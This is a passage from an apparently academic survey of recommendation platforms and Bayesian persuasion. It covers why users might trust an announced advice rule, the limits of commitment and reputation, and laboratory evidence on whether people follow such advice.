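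Users also consider how widely a post circulates. Each user knows how many others have seen a post, and she gives a widely read one more weight because she expects others to respond to it too. With four users who care equally about suiting themselves and about matching the others, each reader gives a post 60% of its full weight if only one other person sees it and 100% if everyone does. She puts the rest of the weight on what she would have expected without reading it.

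Chitiva and Hernández find cases in which hiding a small minority's posts raises the average user's payoff, because it brings people's actions closer together. This depends on users wanting to match each other and not noticing the selection. Separating the two types of user completely doesn't always produce the widest spread of behaviour, since each group then becomes more uniform.

Chitiva and Hernández cite a 2023 field experiment on X in which the feed algorithm promoted conservative content and moved users' opinions in that direction. The effect lasted after the algorithm was switched off. Users who don't correct for the algorithm's selection of posts would behave this way, but users who do might also change their minds if the posts contained arguments new to them. The experiment therefore doesn't show which kind of user is more common.

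## Why should users believe the platform keeps to its rule?

In the two-road example, the driver follows the advice "risky road" because she believes that the app gives it on at most half of the jammed mornings, the limit that her obedience constraint sets. She can't see whether the app keeps to that limit. Suppose the app has announced $q = 0.5$ and wants as many trips on the risky road as possible. Since she follows its advice, it does best to say "risky road" on every jammed morning. Trips on the risky road then rise from 75% of mornings to 100%, and the driver's average travel time rises from 40 minutes to 45.

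A driver who expects this ignores the app's advice and takes the safe road every morning. The app can't change her mind by announcing a smaller $q$, because it would have the same reason to break that promise.

Even a benevolent planner is tempted to break its rule. When each trip saves later drivers 25 minutes, sending someone into a jam still lowers the net social cost by 5 minutes. Once drivers realize this, the social cost is 40 minutes instead of 21.25. Drivers could trust the planner without commitment only if their aims coincided with the planner's, as they do when a trip saves later drivers less than 20 minutes.

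Crawford and Sobel began the study of *cheap talk*, or advice from a sender not bound by a rule, in *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982). In *Information Bargaining* (2025), Lin, Zhu and colleagues summarise the theory as showing that cheap talk can support cooperation if the two sides' aims are fairly close, but not if they are too far apart. They also split commitment into three parts: the sender chooses a rule before the state is known, tells the receiver honestly what it is, and then follows it. By announcing its rule, the platform does at most the second.

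### Counting the recommendations

Drivers may be able to see how often the app recommends each road, even if they can't tell whether the advice fitted the traffic. At $q = 0.5$, the app should recommend the risky road on 75% of mornings. Lin and Liu (*Credible Persuasion*, 2022) call a policy credible if the sender can't gain from any change that leaves these shares unchanged.

To send one more driver into a jam, the app would now have to say "safe road" on one more clear morning. An app that only counts trips gains nothing from this swap. The benevolent planner loses by it, since a trip on a clear morning lowers the social cost by 35 minutes and a trip into a jam by only 5. Both will therefore keep to $q = 0.5$. With the platform's payoff written as $v$, the count is enough if

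$$v(\text{risky},\text{clear})-v(\text{safe},\text{clear})\;\ge\;v(\text{risky},\text{jammed})-v(\text{safe},\text{jammed})$$

Counting how often the app recommends the risky road doesn't keep the platform to its rule if the platform gains more from trips into jams than from trips on clear roads. Suppose a report from a jam saves later drivers 45 minutes and a report from a clear road saves them 5. A trip is worth 25 minutes to the platform on a jammed morning and 15 on a clear one. Out of 100 mornings, the app would say "risky road" on all 50 jammed ones and 25 of the clear ones. The share is still 75%, but the trips average 50 minutes, so drivers would refuse. Even full disclosure isn't credible here, because the platform would gain by sending drivers onto the risky road on jammed mornings instead of clear ones.

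Lin and Liu illustrate this failure with a used-car dealer who earns the same on every sale but would rather keep the good cars. Out of 100 cars, 30 are good, and buyers will only buy a car that has at least a 50% chance of being good. The dealer could promise to pass all the good cars and 30 of the bad ones, then secretly fail every good car and pass 60 bad ones. Buyers would see a 60% pass rate either way, so they don't trust the ratings and no cars sell. A school that gains more from placing a good student than a weak one can credibly promise to pass all its good students and some weak ones.

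American stockbrokers faced a similar test in 2002, when their self-regulating body made firms disclose how often they gave each recommendation. Best and Quigley (2017), in *Persuasion for the Long Run*, cite studies which found that the share of "Buy" recommendations fell from 60% to 42% and that prices reacted more strongly to each "Buy". Share prices had been falling since 2000, so analysts may have had fewer shares to recommend, but that doesn't easily explain why investors took "Buy" more seriously.

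A single driver would struggle to make this check. If the app raised $q$ from 0.5 to 0.6, the share of "risky road" mornings would go from 75% to 80%. Over 100 mornings, chance alone typically moves the share by about 4 points, so she would need 300 or more mornings to notice the change. Comparing records with other drivers doesn't help if they all got the same advice on the same mornings. The check also depends on her prior. If the road is clear on only 40% of mornings, a 75% share means $q$ is 0.58 and her "risky road" trips average 44 minutes.

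### Evidence the platform can't fake

Suppose instead that the app can photograph the road. It chooses the angle but can't fake a picture. From its usual angle, a photo always shows moving traffic on a clear morning, and shows moving traffic with probability $f$ on a jammed morning. If the app took one photo each morning and had to show it, $f = 0.5$ would reproduce the pooling policy. But the app can take several photos and show only the best one.

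Arieli and Stewart (2026), in *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment*, study a sender who privately decides what to investigate and which results to show, while the receiver doesn't know how many investigations the sender could run. Say the app has time for one photo on half of all mornings and for two on the other half, and that the photos vary independently. A jammed road then yields at least one good photo with probability

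$$\tfrac12 f+\tfrac12\bigl[1-(1-f)^2\bigr]$$

which is 0.5 when $f$ is about 0.38. At face value, a good photo would raise the probability of a clear road to 0.72. The driver allows for photos the app may have hidden, arrives at two thirds, and goes. If she sees no photo, or one from an unfamiliar angle, she takes the safe road, so the app can't gain by changing its method. It gets its 75% of mornings without any commitment.

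Arieli and Stewart prove that this works in general if the sender can always run at least one investigation and the receiver has some response that the sender never prefers to the actions in the best policy. Here that response is taking the safe road.

The first condition is fragile in the road example. If the camera fails even rarely, the app can't quite match the result it could get with commitment. On a clear morning with a broken camera, the app can't show that the road is clear, and the driver has to treat its silence as a sign of a jam, because otherwise the app would stay silent on jammed mornings too.

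### A record of past advice

Drivers who take the risky road find out whether it was jammed, and they can tell others. Suppose they do, and that everyone ignores the app for a while after it sends somebody into a jam. Best and Quigley show that such a record can support honesty but not pooling. The app never sends anyone into a jam if it would lose more from being ignored than it gains from the trip, and always does if it would lose less. It will mix the two only if the loss exactly equals the gain, so the extra trips bring it no net benefit. Counting the time it is ignored, the app does as well as if it got a trip on 50% of mornings, the same as under full disclosure, whereas commitment would have given it 75%.

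Mistaken reports make this worse. If one report in ten is wrong, an honest app still gets punished on some clear mornings, and its net result falls to about 44%.

One remedy is to let users check the app's random choices afterwards. In Best and Quigley's version, a seller shakes a coin in a cup in front of the customer, peeks at it, and shows it to the customer only after the customer decides whether to buy. Anyone can then verify the promise "I recommend a bad product only if the coin shows heads". An app could publish an encrypted number each evening, add it to a public lottery number drawn overnight, and release the key the next day. If drivers also report the traffic correctly, the app can commit to $q = 0.5$ without any loss.

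The other remedy is to show users less. A *review aggregator* tests the platform's record after a long run of recommendations and publishes only a rating, good or bad. For example, after every 1,000 "risky road" trips, it might check whether more than a third ended in a jam and, if so, tell drivers to ignore the app for a fixed period. An app with only 300 jams after 980 trips can send the last 20 drivers into jams and still pass. A driver who knew she was number 990 would refuse to follow it, so the aggregator has to hide the date of the test. Her risk of a jam is then the average over the whole run, which is low enough for her to follow the app. The published version, *Persuasion for the long run*, concludes that coarse summary statistics can support any outcome the sender prefers to one-shot cheap talk, without costly punishment.

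Reputation can also work when users are unsure what kind of company is advising them. If they think it might really be bound by its rule, a patient company gains by acting as though it were. Mathevet, Pearce and Stacchetti (2022), in *Reputation for a Degree of Honesty*, note that earlier theory implies reputation can replace legal commitment for an almost perfectly patient institution, if the public considers a wide enough range of kinds of institution possible. In Pei (2020), *Repeated Communication with Private Lying Cost*, the sender privately knows how averse it is to lying. As the strongest aversion that users think possible approaches the gain from a lie, a patient sender's best payoff approaches what it would get with commitment.

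Trust can break down even if the app follows its rule. At $q = 0.5$, about one driver in 13 hits jams on at least six of her first ten "risky road" trips, and she may conclude that the app was lying. In *Persuasion in the Long Run* (2025), receivers start by believing the announced rule but may switch to another explanation of the recommendations and stop responding to them. If the action the sender wants doesn't reveal the state, receivers never stop believing the announced rule when it is the one that is best for the sender in a single round. A driver who takes the risky road learns whether it was jammed, but someone who buys vitamin pills on a website's advice may never learn whether the pills worked, which protects the website's reputation whether or not it is deserved.

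### Threats from users and from a third party

Users could also commit first, by announcing that they will ignore the app unless $q$ is 0. An app that believed them would set $q$ to 0, since honest advice still gets it a trip on half of all mornings. The average driver would then need 35 minutes instead of 40. Lin and colleagues use this possibility in *Information Bargaining* to separate knowing the state from making the first offer, two advantages that the theory usually gives the sender together.

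Researchers tested the idea on language models told to act as rational players. When the sender always made the offers, OpenAI's o3 took 0.66 of the possible 0.67 gain for itself. When the two sides took turns making offers, the final proposer got 0.49 on average. These results don't show how people would play the game.

The threat is hard to carry out. If the app sets $q = 0.25$ anyway, a driver who hears "risky road" expects a 36-minute trip on that road, 4 minutes shorter than if she refuses. A myopic driver therefore follows the advice. She also has to know the true $q$ to decide whether to refuse, so the threat changes who gains from the advice but doesn't make it credible.

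A third party can punish more reliably than a single user. Arieli, Madmon and Tennenholtz (2023), in *Reputation-based Persuasion Platforms*, model a marketplace that gives a seller information about buyers and, for some of that information, requires honest advice in return. If a buyer then gets a bad product, the marketplace expels the seller permanently.

Suppose half of a seller's products are good. An honest seller then sells to half its customers, while a seller expelled for lying makes 0.3 sales per customer elsewhere. A lie gains one sale now and loses 0.2 sales on every later customer. If each customer counts 0.9 times as much to the seller as the one before, the loss adds up to 1.8 sales and the seller stays honest. At 0.8, the loss is only 0.8 sales and the seller lies. Arieli and colleagues find that full honesty is enforceable if the seller is patient enough or expulsion is harsh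 enough. But expulsion also hurts the marketplace and its buyers, and the model assumes that the marketplace has committed to it, so users still have to trust the marketplace to carry it out.

### Advice that users know is inflated

A firm can keep its rule, tell everyone what it is, and still give biased advice that people follow. Peitz and Sobolev (2025), in *Inflated Recommendations*, study a firm that sells one product to two kinds of customer. Suppose the product costs $75 to make. Flexible customers value it at $100. Picky customers value it at $110 if it suits them and $30 if it doesn't. Both cases are equally likely, and only the firm knows whether the product suits them.

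If the firm charges everyone $100 and recommends the product only to picky customers it suits, each of them gains $10. The firm can reduce their average gain to zero by also recommending the product to one in seven of the picky customers it doesn't suit. A picky customer who gets the recommendation then has a 7/8 chance of a good match and values the product at $100 on average, so she buys. Out of every eight such buyers, seven gain $10 and one loses $70.

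The bias persists because nobody can do better by ignoring the recommendations. A picky customer gains nothing on average by buying, the same as if she refuses. Society loses because each bad match leaves someone with a $75 product that she values at $30.

This is profitable only if the firm has both kinds of customer. If everyone were picky, it would charge $110 and advise honestly. With these numbers, it inflates its recommendations when fewer than about 76% of customers are picky. Above that share, it earns more by selling to picky customers at $110 with honest advice and sending flexible ones to a less convenient sales channel, which is as bad for each of them as paying $10 more.

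For this reason, a law that requires honest recommendations can backfire. Suppose a separate platform gives the advice and takes a share of the seller's profit, and half of the customers are picky. Without the law, bad matches waste about $1.60 per customer. With the law, the platform prefers to earn its money from picky customers alone, so flexible ones use the inconvenient channel and the waste rises to $5. Consumers are no worse off, since they gained nothing before. If fewer than about 37% are picky, the law eliminates the waste.

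All this assumes that customers know the one-in-seven figure. Once they believe it, the firm would like to recommend the product to everybody, because it earns $25 on every extra sale. Peitz and Sobolev suggest that a few early customers might report what the firm recommended and how it turned out. The firm could also publish the share of picky customers who get a recommendation, which should be 57%. That count would be enough, because the firm earns the same $25 whether or not the product suits the buyer.

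### What publishing the rule would settle

A navigation company can publish its rule, including the code, without giving drivers a new reason to disobey, because the theory already assumes they know the announced $q$. Publishing the traffic data would give them one. A driver who knows that the app sends people into half of all jams will still go when it tells her to, but not if she can see that the road is jammed today.

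| What drivers can see | Would they notice if $q$ rose from 0.5 to 1? | Would they notice if the app swapped clear mornings for jammed ones? | Does "risky road" persuade them at $q = 0.5$? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The announced rule | No | No | No, if they expect the app to break it |
| The rule and the share of mornings with each recommendation | Yes, in time | No | Yes, unless the platform gains more from trips into jams |
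| The rule and, each evening, that day's advice, traffic and random draw | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the platform cares enough about future trips |
| The traffic before they set out | Yes | Yes | No, they avoid every jam |

The third row suits roads where today's traffic doesn't help predict tomorrow's. If a road's condition lasts, the company would have to delay releasing the record, as with the log of trips in the model with a changing road.

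Publishing the code doesn't prove that the company's servers run it or that the inputs are accurate. An app could follow its rule exactly after wrongly classing a jammed road as clear. Rules also change without notice. Peitz and Sobolev cite a *Wall Street Journal* report that Amazon altered its secret ranking algorithm in 2018 to favor more profitable listings. An outside auditor could check the code, the inputs and the dates of any changes, but drivers would then have to trust the auditor.

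Publishing the rule also does not make it generous to drivers. Drivers who saw that $q = 0.5$ would have no reason to disobey the recommendations, but they would have a good reason to switch to a rival platform with a lower $q$.

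## Do people follow such advice in experiments?

In the laboratory, researchers can test whether people behave like the theory's sophisticated users, because they can tell participants the exact rule for making recommendations and have a computer follow it. In these experiments, people follow advice more often when it is in their interest, but they also reject a good deal of advice they should take and follow some that is against their interest.

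### Two options for four people

Dasgupta, Fiala and Mol (2024), in *For the 'Greater Good'*, recruited 2,600 Americans online and put them in groups of four, with two places in option A and two in option B. Option A was worth 300 points to everyone, while the value of B differed from person to person. Each participant named the option she preferred. The computer then went through the group in random order and gave each person her choice if a place was left.

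Each participant chose between A and B in two scenarios. In the first, B was worth 300 points with probability 60%, and 100 or 500 with probability 20% each, so on average it was worth as much as A. In the second, each possible value of B was 100 points lower.

Some participants learned only these odds, and others learned exactly what B was worth to them. A third set learned the odds and got a private recommendation. They knew that the computer chose the allocation with the highest total for the group, breaking ties at random, and recommended to each person her part in it.

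A participant advised to choose B can infer that B is probably worth more to her than to most of her group. By Bayes' rule, the chance that B has its highest value rises from 20% to about 39%, and the chance that it has its lowest falls from 20% to about 1%. In the first scenario, B is then worth 374 points on average, so she should take it. In the second, it is worth 274 on average, less than A, so she should choose A instead. She should follow advice to choose A in both scenarios.

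| | Followed "A" | Theory | Followed "B" | Theory |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First scenario | 79.6% | 100% | 68.5% | 100% |
| Second scenario | 95.4% | 100% | 38.1% | 0% |

Overall, about 71.5% of participants chose the option the computer recommended. In the first scenario, following the recommendation was worth 74 points on average, a quarter of the value of A, but about a quarter of participants refused. They refused the uncertain option more often than the safe one.

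In theory, advice should have produced the highest possible total in the first scenario, about 1,348 points per group. Groups with advice averaged 1,262 points, which was not significantly different from the 1,278 averaged by groups with full information. Groups that knew only the odds averaged 1,195, significantly less than both. In the second scenario, full information gave 1,077 points, significantly more than advice (1,031) or the odds alone (1,010). Advice and the odds alone did not differ significantly, as theory predicts. However, when the researchers changed the order of the people within each group, advice did significantly better than the odds alone in 4 of 23 new orderings, so it may have helped a little.

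Dasgupta and colleagues think the 38% who followed "B" against their own interest did so largely because of misunderstanding. Among participants who got recommendations, those who failed at least one question about the rules made the right choice in the second scenario 76.9% of the time, compared with 84.8% for the rest. But misunderstanding explains only part of the problem, because the participants who passed every question, about a third of the group, still made about a quarter of the mistakes. Kindness doesn't seem to be the reason, since only 0.7% of participants said they had wanted to help others.

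Partial updating on the advice can't easily explain the refusals in the first scenario either. Dasgupta and colleagues calculate that, across the usual range of attitudes to risk, even a participant who moved only halfway from her prior to the correct posterior should have obeyed. Many participants probably didn't use the recommendation to revise the odds at all. When asked for their reasons, 62.5% talked about risk, and about half of all participants either said they had ignored the recommendation or didn't mention it.

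These people made each choice once, with no feedback between the two, and about half failed an attention check at the end. People who use an app every day have more chance to learn how good its advice is.

### How much people must gain before they obey

In *Persuading an audience*, Ziegler (2023) gave 432 participants 60 rounds of practice and varied how much they could gain by following recommendations. In each round, two people separately decided whether to work on a project that was equally likely to be easy or difficult. Not working paid 170 points. Working paid more on an easy project and much less on a difficult one. A computer "manager" always recommended work on easy projects and sometimes recommended it on difficult ones, according to a plan that both people could see.

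Ziegler used three versions of the plan. In the cautious version, a person who heard "work" gained at least 22 points on average by obeying. In the second version, close to the limit set by the obedience constraint, she gained less than 5. In the third, which went beyond the limit, she lost more than 5.

Participants followed about 90% of recommendations under the cautious plan, 78% near the limit and 66% beyond it. These figures include advice not to work, which was easy to accept. In theory, compliance should be complete up to the limit and then drop sharply, as it did in the two-road example. In the experiment it fell gradually, starting before the limit. Near the limit, the manager recommended work more often than under the cautious plan, but people worked no more often, so the manager gained nothing by going to the limit.

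Much of this caution came from dislike of risk. Ziegler also offered each participant a lottery with the same odds and average payoffs as the advice, but with no partner. About 86% took the lottery that matched the cautious plan, and about 44% took the one that matched the plan near the limit. Participants were also slightly too pessimistic after hearing "work", underestimating the probability of an easy project by 8 percentage points on average. Given their beliefs, though, their choices were close to the best available.

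### Private and public advice

Ziegler also compared public advice, where both people always heard the same thing, with private advice, where the manager told only one of them to work on a difficult project. In half of the sessions, each person earned less if her partner also worked, much as drivers slow each other down. In theory, private advice should raise the share of people who work in this case by about 4 percentage points. The actual difference was less than 1 point and not statistically significant.

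In the other sessions, people earned more when both worked, and public advice was predicted to have an advantage of 3 points but had one of 9. Public advice did better than predicted in both cases because participants were about 5 points more likely to follow it.

Ziegler describes two problems with private advice. It is harder to think through, because each person has to guess what the other was told, and participants responded to it less consistently. Participants also seem to dislike unequal treatment. Those who had been badly advised to work on a difficult project became less willing to work afterwards, but only when the advice was private and their partner had been spared it. Neighbours whom a navigation app sends down different roads may feel the same resentment if they compare trips.

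In a second experiment with 360 participants, people took the manager's role and earned money whenever someone worked. They chose public advice in 55% of rounds, and did so more often when working together paid better. They typically chose the plan that was best for them in theory, which left the others with almost no gain. They knew that pushing harder would reduce compliance, but underestimated by how much.

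### Doubts about the other players

Even a person who understands her advice may refuse it because she doubts that others will follow theirs. Duffy and Feltovich (2010) tested this in *Correlated Equilibria, Good and Bad* with 192 participants playing a game called Chicken. Two players each choose to dare or to yield. If both yield, each gets 7 points. If only one dares, that player gets 9 and the other gets 3. If both dare, they get nothing. Without advice, one equilibrium has each player daring 40% of the time and earning 5.4 points on average.

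Each participant played 20 rounds with private recommendations and 20 without, against changing opponents. The computer drew the recommendations from one of four published distributions:

| Advice | Is it best to obey if the other player does? | Points each if both obey | Share of advice followed | Share followed by chance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "Good" | Yes | 6.33 | 73.3% | 53.1% |
| Coin toss for who dares | Yes | 6 | 67.2% | 50.0% |
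| "Bad" | Yes | 4.8 | 54.1% | 48.3% |
| "Very good" | No | 6.8 | 59.9% | 58.0% |

The last column shows how often choices would have matched the advice if players had ignored it and played the equilibrium without advice.

The "very good" advice is like a first-best policy issued without regard to obedience. It tells both players to yield 80% of the time, and otherwise tells one to dare and the other to yield. A player told to yield knows that the other was told the same with probability 8/9, so she gets 6.56 points on average by yielding and 8 by daring. Participants followed this advice hardly more often than by chance, and in the last five rounds they followed it 50.8% of the time. Compliance with the "good" advice rose to 76.2% over the same rounds.

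People mostly ignored the "bad" advice, which satisfies the obedience constraints but makes both players worse off than they would be with no advice. This makes sense because there is always another equilibrium in which everyone ignores the advice, and here both players do better in it. Among advice that satisfied the constraints, people followed the advice that made them better off.

Participants averaged only 5.44 points with good advice, compared with 5.39 without any. They would have averaged 6.33 if both players had always followed the good advice. Average earnings did not differ significantly among the four kinds of advice.

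Cason and Sharma (2007), in *Recommended Play and Correlated Equilibria*, studied why people refuse recommendations. In another version of Chicken, participants followed about 80% of them but were reluctant to follow certain ones. A player told to yield earns 21 points on average whether she yields or dares, if she is sure the other player will obey. If she thinks he will sometimes yield when told to dare, she does better to dare.

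When Cason and Sharma replaced the other player with a robot that always followed its advice, people followed the advice they received. They still did when another person received the robot's earnings, which suggests that concern about the other person's payoff was not the obstacle. Users of a real platform can't be sure that others will follow its advice. An app might reassure them somewhat by publishing how many drivers follow its directions, provided the number is high.

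### Doubts about the adviser

In all of these experiments, the adviser couldn't break its rule. Fréchette, Lizzeri and Perego (2022), in *Rules and Commitment in Communication*, varied how firmly the rule bound the adviser. The adviser, called the sender, wanted another participant, the receiver, to guess that a ball was red. The ball came from an urn with one red ball and two blue ones, and the receiver earned money only for a correct guess. The sender announced a plan for which message to send for each colour. With a known probability, the message came from this plan. Otherwise, it came from a plan that the sender could secretly change after seeing the ball.

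The study had 384 student participants. Its 2021 working-paper version shows that receivers took account of how often the sender was bound by the announced plan. When the sender was always bound, receivers guessed red 40 percentage points more often if the plan made "red" believable than if it didn't. When the sender was bound only 20% of the time, the gap was 6 points. People therefore pay little attention to an announced plan when they expect the sender to break it, as the theory of cheap talk predicts.

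With a fully bound sender who could lie, the correlation between the ball's colour and the receiver's guess should have been 0.5. Given the plans that senders actually chose, receivers who drew the right conclusions would have reached 0.34, but real receivers reached only 0.22. Fréchette and colleagues find that most receivers still behaved consistently, each guessing red when the probability of a red ball exceeded a personal cutoff. These cutoffs differed between people. In a version with two possible messages instead of three, behaviour was similar and slightly less erratic.

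### Sellers who recommend everything

Galat and Rizoiu (2026), in *How Far Can an Agent Push?*, tested advice without any commitment. They entered computer programs in a competition called GLEE, in which players bargain, trade and persuade each other in live games. In the persuasion game, a seller advises a buyer in each of 20 rounds. A product is of high quality with probability $p$, in which case it is worth $v$ to the buyer. It costs $c$ either way. The seller always recommends good products and recommends a share $q$ of the bad ones. A buyer who knows $q$ should obey up to

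$$q^*=\min\{1,s\},\qquad s=\frac{p}{1-p}\left(\frac{v}{c}-1\right)$$

This is the earlier limit for two states and two actions, with a gain of $v-c$ on a good product and a loss of $c$ on a bad one. If $p$ is 0.5 and a good product is worth 1.5 times its price, then $s$ is 0.5 and the seller can recommend half of the bad products. When $s$ is 1 or more, the average product is worth at least its price, so a buyer should buy everything even if the advice is uninformative.

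Galat and Rizoiu assigned $q$ at random in 7,391 games and fixed their analysis in advance. Where $s$ was at least 1, honest sellers sold in 61.3% of rounds and sellers who recommended everything sold in 80.7%. The gain of 19.4 percentage points is about half what theory predicts for buyers who always obey. Where $s$ was below 1, recommending everything lowered sales by 6.7 points compared with honest advice. Theory predicts a much larger loss, since a buyer who knew the seller recommended everything should have stopped buying. But these sellers announced no rule, so buyers had to learn it from their purchases. Sellers who recommended everything sold in 78% of games in the first round, but by the sixth their rate had fallen to 46%, the same as that of honest sellers.

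Buyers seemed to want a margin here as well. Where $s$ was between 1 and 2, recommending everything did worse than the more moderate strategy used by Galat and Rizoiu's main program, although buyers should still have followed the advice. Where $s$ was above 2, recommending everything did better. Galat and Rizoiu noticed this pattern only after the main analysis, so it is weaker evidence than the randomized comparisons. The wording of the advice made little difference, and elaborate sales talk did no better than a standard text or a simple "yes" or "no".

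The buyers were a changing mix of software agents and humans. Galat and Rizoiu don't report how many were human, but the competition ranked more than 440 agents in persuasion, so many of the buyers may have been programs. The results therefore can't show whether people alone would respond to a pushy seller as this mix did.

### When simpler advice does better

If a platform designs its policy for sophisticated users, people will follow its recommendations less often than it expects, especially near the limit. Whether it should switch to a simpler policy depends on how much it could gain from the complicated one.

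In the two-road example where a trip saves later drivers 25 minutes, pooling up to the limit lowers the social cost by 18.75 minutes compared with having no app, and full disclosure lowers it by 17.5 minutes. Pooling is therefore better only if drivers follow "risky road" at least 93% as often as they would under full disclosure. In Ziegler's experiment, compliance near the limit was about 87% of compliance under the cautious plan. If drivers behaved similarly, full disclosure would be better.

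Private advice on a crowded road has more to gain. In the example where the app sends half of the drivers down the second road on good days, the average cost is 0.875, compared with 1 if the app publishes the state. Suppose that a random share $e$ of drivers do the opposite of what the app tells them. On good days these mistakes cancel out, and half of the drivers still take the second road. On bad days a share $e$ of them end up there, and the overall average cost becomes

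$$0.875+\frac{e+e^2}{2}$$

The average cost with private advice stays below 1 as long as fewer than about 21% of drivers disobey. Drivers would also make mistakes if the app published the state, which would raise the average cost to $1+e^2$. If the error rate $e$ is the same in both cases, private advice is at least as good for any $e$. It is worse only if drivers make many more mistakes with private advice than with the published state, and the 5-point difference that Ziegler found is too small to make it worse.

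Most of this evidence comes from students and paid online volunteers who knew the rule exactly. Mensch notes that evidence on persuasion outside the laboratory is sparse. He gives two examples, a 2025 study by Vatter of quality scores for health insurance plans and a 2026 study by Hopenhayn and Saeedi of coarse ratings. Both estimate models that assume a particular form for the designer's problem, and both concern ratings, which leave users to decide what to do.
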